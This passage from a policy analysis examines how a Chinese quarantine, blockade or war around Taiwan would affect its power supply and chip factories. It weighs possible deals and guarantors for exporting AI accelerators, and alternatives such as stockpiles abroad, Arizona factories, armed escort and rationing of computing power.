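*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 war games, set in 2028, that CSIS ran for a blockade and for open war. In 21 games, the researchers fixed how much force each side could use and played out 20 weeks of the blockade. In the other five, about 50 outside experts chose whether to escalate. The researchers worked out which merchant ships would sail, how many would get through, and how much electricity and industry their cargo would support. Nobody from China took part, and the experts tried to make effective moves instead of predicting what real governments would do. The games are therefore better evidence about fuel and shipping than about what China would agree to.

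China has already begun to practise parts of a quarantine. In June 2026 its coast guard asked merchant ships near Taiwan where they had come from and where they were going, according to Blanchard's *China Coast Guard harassing merchant ships* (2026). MarineLink's *Taiwan Says Sovereignty Cannot be Violated* (2026) quotes Chinese state media as saying that one patrol had "inspected 198 passing vessels". Most of these inspections were probably radio calls. The patrols off the east coast have since become regular, and Taiwanese officials believe they are practice for a blockade, according to gCaptain's *Taiwan Says China Harassing Shipping With East Coast Patrol* (2026). In the judgement of the consultancy Continuum Economics, in its note *Taiwan*, the chance of a full quarantine is 20 per cent, and the chance of some step beyond radio calls in 2027 or 2028 is more than 50 per cent.

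### How long the chip factories could run

Taiwan imports roughly 98 per cent of its energy, according to FDD (2025), another Washington research institute. Gas generates 50.6 per cent of the island's electricity and coal 31.2 per cent. In February 2026 Taiwan had enough oil for five months but enough gas for only 11 days, according to energy agency figures in SETN's *封鎖啟示錄* (2026). The oil reserve helps the electricity supply less than its size suggests, because Taiwan burns very little oil in power stations.

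Cancian's team calculated what would happen if nothing at all reached the island:

| Time | What has run out | Electricity, compared with normal | Chip factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | Nothing | Close to 100% | Running normally |
| Week 3 | Gas | 73% | Running normally, while most other manufacturing halves |
| Week 9 | Coal | 24% | Stopped |
| Week 21 | Oil | 17% | Stopped |
| Week 36 | Food stocks | 17% | Stopped |

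Chip factories last until week 9 in the model because the researchers assumed that Taiwan's government would put them ahead of other industry. When electricity falls to 40 per cent of normal, the model cuts the supply to chip and electronics factories by 44 per cent to protect homes. At 20 per cent of normal, the factories get only 8 per cent of their usual electricity and nearly all production stops. A real government might cut them off sooner. According to Fox News, analysts at FDD expect that leaders would have to choose between hospitals and chipmakers within weeks.

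Two of the model's assumptions are probably too optimistic. It includes Taiwan's last nuclear reactor, which closed in May 2025 and had provided about 6 per cent of the island's generating capacity. It also assumes that chipmaking materials are light enough to fly in. Cancian acknowledges that civilian aircraft would need waivers to carry some of the hazardous chemicals and gases, and factories now receive many of their chemicals by sea.

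If negotiations took almost three months, as they did for the grain agreement, Taiwan's chip factories would stop about a month before anyone signed. But in a version of the calculation that adds rationing, compulsory power saving and two more weeks of fuel, chip production does not halve until week 12, and most of the economy keeps running until week 18.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 tested Taiwan's gas supply less severely than a blockade would. CPC, the state oil and gas company, said in June that Qatari gas might start arriving again in early September if the strait reopened (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). Domestic supply was still stable in late July, after the strait had closed again (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*), but it was expensive. The government proposed an extra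 budget of $19.8 billion, with nearly 70 per cent for energy subsidies and investment (Eco-Business, *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*). As with helium, Taiwan could buy gas elsewhere because its own ports were open.

### A deal under a quarantine

A quarantine would make passage easy to arrange, because China would let approved cargo through. Shippers could file the Chinese declarations one by one, without a treaty. Accelerators might not need approval at first, since the CSIS scenarios cover ships entering Taiwan and accelerators leave by air. But The Strategist's *The Taiwan scenarios 1* suggests that China could claim outbound shipments need inspection too.

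Requiring companies to file customs declarations with China would give China most of what it wanted. Each declaration would treat Taiwan's trade as subject to Chinese customs law, and China would learn who was buying every shipment. A quarantine would also do little harm to China's own trade, according to The Strategist, so China would have no urgent reason to end it. Taiwan's government might forbid companies to file, and some cargo would then stop because of Taiwan's order as well as China's.

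Cancian suggests a compromise in which Taiwan accepts international observers in its customs houses. Taiwanese officers would keep inspecting the cargo, and the observers would report what they saw to China. China could announce that Taiwan's trade was under supervision, while Taiwan could say that its own officers were still in charge. For accelerators, the observers could be the same neutral witnesses who seal the crates.

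Such a plan would have to be ready in advance. If shipping companies accepted the Chinese rules within a week, as in the single-port scenario, Taiwan would be asking China to give up a system that already worked.

### A deal under a blockade

In a full blockade, it would be easier to get finished accelerators out of Taiwan than to get fuel in. China would be trying to make life on the island hard enough that Taiwan gave in. Gas for the power stations would relieve that pressure, but flying out a few planeloads of chips a day would not.

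Letting the chips through the blockade could also help China by calming other governments. Cancian cites a Bloomberg estimate that a blockade answered only with sanctions would cost the world economy $5 trillion in a year. Some of the countries losing money might be more willing to oppose China if they also lost their supply of chips.

But the same shortage could work in China's favour. Cancian warns that some countries might press Taiwan to submit because they want chip shipments to resume. China might prefer to wait and let Taiwan's customers apply that pressure. Taiwan would gain export income from a deal, and would probably have to accept inspection at a neutral airport in return.

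Ordinary trade between Taiwan and China might continue without any deal. China supplies 37 per cent of Taiwan's non-energy imports, and in Cancian's model Taiwanese manufacturing falls by about a fifth without them. Because its factories need Taiwanese chips, China could exempt its own trade from the blockade, much as the Union let cotton through its blockade of the South during the American Civil War. Taiwan could then use the chips as a bargaining tool only if it was prepared to stop selling them, which would reduce its income and imports when it was already short of both.

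Taiwan could not expect to force the route open alone. In the war games where China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out, China destroyed 40 per cent of the ships heading for Taiwan, even though American munitions reached the island.

### A deal during open war

If the United States joined the war, China would have a strong reason to stop accelerators from reaching American companies, and Taiwan might be unable to make any. In one war game, China bombed Taiwan's power system while American forces refrained from striking the Chinese mainland. Electricity fell to zero in week 5 and did not rise above 10 per cent of normal afterwards. A promise to let cargo through would not help a factory without electricity, so an agreement would also have to protect the power system.

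Taiwan could reduce this danger by protecting power stations and stocking spare parts. In a second version of the game, each ton of munitions did half as much damage and repairs went twice as fast. Electricity then fell no lower than 47 per cent and recovered fully by week 20.

The most plausible wartime deal is a single evacuation of finished accelerators and stranded aircraft, similar to the IMO's evacuation of ships from the Gulf. A longer arrangement would probably have to wait for a ceasefire. One of the five free-play games ended with such an arrangement. After several battles over convoys, China, Taiwan and Japan agreed that Chinese and Japanese ships would jointly escort merchant ships to the island.

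That outcome resembles the grain agreement, but two other games reached the highest level of conventional violence. In another, China offered to end the blockade if Taiwan's president stepped down and American forces left, and play stopped before a settlement. When Taiwanese citizens played Taiwan's side, they refused to discuss any concessions.

| | Quarantine | Blockade | Open war |
|---|---|---|---|
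| Accelerators going out | Likely, on Chinese terms | Possible | Unlikely, apart from one evacuation |
| Production inputs coming in | Likely, on Chinese terms | Possible for light cargo, unlikely for fuel | Very unlikely before a ceasefire |
| Who would inspect | Chinese customs, or Taiwanese customs with observers | A joint team in a third country | Neutral observers, if anyone |
| What China would gain | Some recognition of its authority | Calmer foreign governments and continued chip supplies | Little |
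| What Taiwan would concede | Some control of its trade | Inspection of its exports | Possibly political demands, to get a ceasefire |

### Taiwan's disputed status

Russia's veto power in the UN Security Council did not prevent the 2022 grain agreement, because Guterres and Erdoğan brokered it without needing a council resolution. China's veto power would let it block a resolution ordering it to open a route, but would not prevent an agreement that China wanted.

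Taiwan's exclusion from the UN is a more serious obstacle. Since 1971 the UN has recognised the government in Beijing as China's only representative, and it treats Taiwan as part of China. The Secretary-General could hardly sign a document with Taiwan's government over China's objection. Taiwan is also outside the UN's civil aviation agency, but Taiwanese controllers manage the airspace around the island and would have to be part of any system for warning armed forces about cargo flights. Another country might therefore have to pass messages between them and the UN.

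Taiwan and China have reached practical agreements before without recognising each other. In 1990 their Red Cross organisations agreed on how to return people who had crossed the strait illegally. Two nominally private bodies, Taiwan's Straits Exchange Foundation and China's Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits, signed 23 agreements between 2008 and 2015, including ones on flights, shipping and customs cooperation. China cut off this channel in 2016, after Taiwan elected a president who would not endorse the "1992 Consensus", a formula under which both sides belong to one China. It has since rejected offers of talks from the current president, Lai Ching-te.

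Mirror agreements could use similar substitutes. China could sign with Singapore's government, for example, while a Taiwanese trade office signed the same text with its Singaporean counterpart. The United States and Japan already make agreements with Taiwan through nominally unofficial offices. The documents could call Taiwan a "separate customs territory", the term under which it joined the World Trade Organization in 2002. That term suits an agreement about cargo, and China has already accepted it.

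The text could also state that nothing in it affects either side's claim. Britain and Argentina used such a clause in 1989, seven years after fighting over the Falkland Islands, so that they could discuss fishing and flights without settling who owned the islands. A similar clause would protect Taiwan's legal position but might not stop China from using the inspections as propaganda. MarineLink's *Taiwan “Expels” Chinese Ships from Restricted Waters* (2026) describes a recording from June 2026 in which a Chinese officer told Taiwanese ships, "These are waters under Chinese jurisdiction". China would probably present any inspection it took part in as more proof of that jurisdiction.

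Mirror agreements would therefore settle who signs but not who has authority over the cargo, so Taiwan would be safer if Chinese inspectors worked only in a third country, as Russia's inspectors did in Türkiye.

### Who could act as guarantor

Japan has the most useful position. Its nearest island, Yonaguni, is about 100 kilometres from Taiwan, and planes carrying accelerators to the United States could stop at a Japanese airport without a long detour. Inspectors there could also check wafers, photoresist and other Japanese goods on their way to Taiwan. But Japan is an American ally, and Cancian found that American forces needed its bases at every level of fighting. China might accept inspections there during a quarantine, or during a blockade in which the United States had not joined the fighting, but would be much less likely to accept them in open war.

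Singapore would be easier for both sides to trust. It hosted the first high-level talks between the two sides' exchange bodies in 1993 and Xi Jinping's meeting with Taiwan's president in 2015. However, it is more than 3,000 kilometres from Taiwan, and planes bound for the United States would have to fly in the wrong direction to reach it. Unlike Türkiye in the Black Sea, Singapore also cannot keep foreign warships out of the area.

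An agreement might have to divide Türkiye's role between Singapore and Japan. Singapore would run the office and supply the inspectors, and planes would stop at a civilian airport in Japan. Both countries could expose a breach and withdraw their help, but neither could do much to punish China. If China stopped the flights, their best response would be to organise a joint complaint by other buyers.

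### Five flights a day and four gas tankers a week

Suppose that, a few weeks into a blockade, China agrees to let five cargo planes leave Taiwan each day after inspection. They could carry all of Nvidia's estimated sales and leave some room for other companies' accelerators. On the way back, they could bring up to 500 tonnes a day of memory chips, wafers, chemicals and spare parts. China also lets in a fixed number of gas tankers each week, and in return Taiwan keeps selling ordinary chips to Chinese factories.

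Whether the planes had new accelerators to carry would depend largely on the number of gas tankers. Taiwan normally uses about six tankers of gas a week, about five of which fuel the power stations that generate half of the island's electricity. Each tanker used for power therefore provides about 10 per cent of normal electricity. Once coal had run out, and without the nuclear reactor in Cancian's model, other sources would provide about 18 per cent.

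| Gas tankers a week | Electricity, compared with normal | Likely effect on chip factories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | Nearly all production stops |
| One | 28% | Most production stops |
| Two | 38% | Factories lose almost half their electricity |
| Four | 58% | Most production continues |

By these rough estimates, the deal would need about four tankers a week, or one for every nine flights, if Taiwan continues to put chipmakers ahead of other industry. Inspecting the tankers should be fairly easy. Nobody can hide missiles in a tank of liquid gas at minus 162 degrees Celsius, so inspectors would need to search only the deck, engine room and crew quarters.

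The deal would most likely fail before anyone signed it, because four tankers a week would undo much of the blockade. Taiwan would have more than half its normal electricity, enough for most homes as well as chip factories. China would give up its main source of pressure for ordinary chips that it might be able to buy anyway.

China might offer one tanker a week instead. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, so one tanker would be about enough for its factories alone. Taiwan's government would then have to run them at full power while many homes had electricity for only part of the day. It might refuse, and China could then say it had offered to keep the chips moving. If the government accepted, the public might turn against it.

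Even if China agreed to four tankers, the gas deliveries would probably break down before the flights did. Taiwan's three main gas terminals are on its west coast, within range of Chinese missiles, according to the FDD paper. China could delay the tankers without attacking the terminals, by asking for more checks or complaining that Taiwan's armed forces were using electricity generated from the gas.

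Taiwan's storage tanks hold enough gas for 11 days at the normal rate of use, or about 16 days at the rate four tankers a week would supply. If the tanks were full when deliveries stopped, Taiwan would have a little over two weeks to respond. It could stop selling chips to China, but many Chinese factories probably hold more than two weeks' stock, so Taiwan would run short of electricity before China ran short of chips. The accelerator factories would stop, the wafers inside some machines would be ruined, and within days the planes would have little left to carry.

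Taiwan could make the deal more durable by insisting that China let it fill its gas tanks before the first accelerators left, and by keeping loaded tankers in its harbours. By Cancian's estimate, five tankers hold about a week's gas, which would bring Taiwan's reserve to more than three weeks at the reduced rate. Even then, China's chips would probably last longer than Taiwan's gas.

### Stocks and factories outside Taiwan

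Companies could prepare for a blockade by stockpiling accelerators abroad. A two-month stockpile would cost around $72 billion, and customers are already buying everything Nvidia can make. If Nvidia set aside a tenth of its output, filling the stockpile would take 20 months, and the oldest accelerators might be out of date by then.

Factories elsewhere could supply chips for longer than a stockpile. TSMC's original plan for its first Arizona plant was 20,000 wafers a month. A GB300 accelerator uses two large pieces of silicon, and one wafer yields perhaps 50 good pieces, so that output would be enough for about 500,000 accelerators a month, close to Nvidia's estimated sales of 1.5 million a quarter. But Nvidia shares the plant with Apple, AMD and others, and the newer Rubin accelerators need a more advanced process that TSMC did not plan to use in Arizona until 2027.

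Packaging is the more immediate gap if the Arizona wafers still have to be packaged in Taiwan. Amkor, an American company, began building an advanced packaging plant in Arizona in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. It expects to spend $7 billion on the whole site, about a tenth of the cost of the two-month stockpile. South Korea could still supply the HBM, which would not have to pass through Taiwan.

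Replacing Taiwan completely would take much longer. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, but Cancian says that building comparable factories outside Taiwan could take a decade. Factories abroad could therefore supply some accelerators by the end of the 2020s, but not enough to replace all of Taiwan's output.

### Other routes and armed escort

An airlift could easily carry finished accelerators. Cancian's team estimated that supplying Taiwan with food and other bare essentials by air would take 860 flights a day and nearly all of America's large military transport aircraft. The planes would return almost empty, and a day's output of Nvidia racks would fill only about 1 per cent of them. But Taiwan would have only about 20 per cent of its normal electricity, so its chip factories would soon stop. The airlift would also depend on China choosing not to shoot at the planes.

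Smugglers could carry a substantial share of the trade. The low-profile boats used by drug traffickers each hold about five tons, enough for the trays of six or seven GB300 racks, worth about $30 million. Cancian dismisses these boats as far too small to supply Taiwan, but about 35 trips a day would carry all of Nvidia's estimated sales. China would probably catch many of the boats, and smugglers could not bring in gas.

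Taiwan is also looking for safer sources of gas. In October 2026 its government said that CPC would invest up to $4.4 billion in a project in Alaska and buy 6 million tonnes of gas a year once production began, according to Enerdata's *Taiwan will invest USD4.4bn in the Alaska LNG project* (2026). This is about a quarter of Taiwan's gas imports. The tankers would cross the Pacific and avoid the Strait of Hormuz, but China could still stop them near Taiwan.

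Armed escort is the only one of these methods that could bring in enough fuel without China's consent. In one game, American and Chinese forces fought over convoys at sea but did not attack each other's territory. China destroyed all five ships in the first convoy, but over 20 weeks the United States and Taiwan sent 1,884 shiploads and lost 11 per cent of them. Taiwan's economy was back to normal by week 13. By the end of the game, however, the United States had lost 206 fighter aircraft and 25 warships, and Cancian's figures imply about 3,700 deaths on the American and Taiwanese side.

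Some American analysts think these losses would be too high. At the launch of the study, Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a research group that favours fewer military commitments, argued that American interests in a blockade would not justify fighting, and that the United States could reduce its dependence on Taiwanese chips by investing elsewhere. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute replied that letting China succeed would weaken the rules that protect other countries, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). Accelerators alone would be a poor reason to accept these losses, but a president who sent escorts would probably be doing so to defend Taiwan, and the chips would be one benefit.

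### Rationing computing power

Governments could also share out the accelerators that already exist. If Nvidia's sales have doubled each year, its total sales to date are about six times those of its latest quarter. Three months of lost deliveries would then have added about one-sixth to total computing power. A government could make up that amount for hospitals, defence or scientific research by diverting computing power from less urgent uses, such as making videos or training another commercial model.

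Rationing could begin within days if the legal powers were ready, and it would need no agreement with China. Most accelerators are in a fairly small number of large data centres, whose owners already decide which customers get priority. Rationing would mainly hurt the AI companies and customers that lost access.

Rationing would become harder as the blockade continued. Accelerators that failed could not be replaced, and demand would keep growing. Companies would argue about which uses were urgent, and a government might favour its own projects or the firms with the best lobbyists. In a blockade lasting a year or more, rationing could protect essential services but not the growth that AI companies had planned. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could keep expanding by buying accelerators made in China.

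| Alternative | Main cost | Time needed | What it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators stored abroad | About $72 billion for two months' supply | 20 months at a tenth of output | A short interruption |
| Packaging in Arizona | $7 billion for Amkor's site | Production planned for early 2028 | Processors made in Arizona |
| Chip factories in Arizona | $165 billion promised by TSMC | About four years for the first plant | A growing share of Taiwan's output |
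| Airlift | Nearly all large American military transports | Probably weeks | Finished accelerators, but not enough power to make more |
| Armed escort | Thousands of deaths and dozens of warships | About 13 weeks to restore the economy | Fuel, inputs and exports |
| Rationing | Lost access for less urgent users | Days to weeks | Essential uses of existing accelerators |
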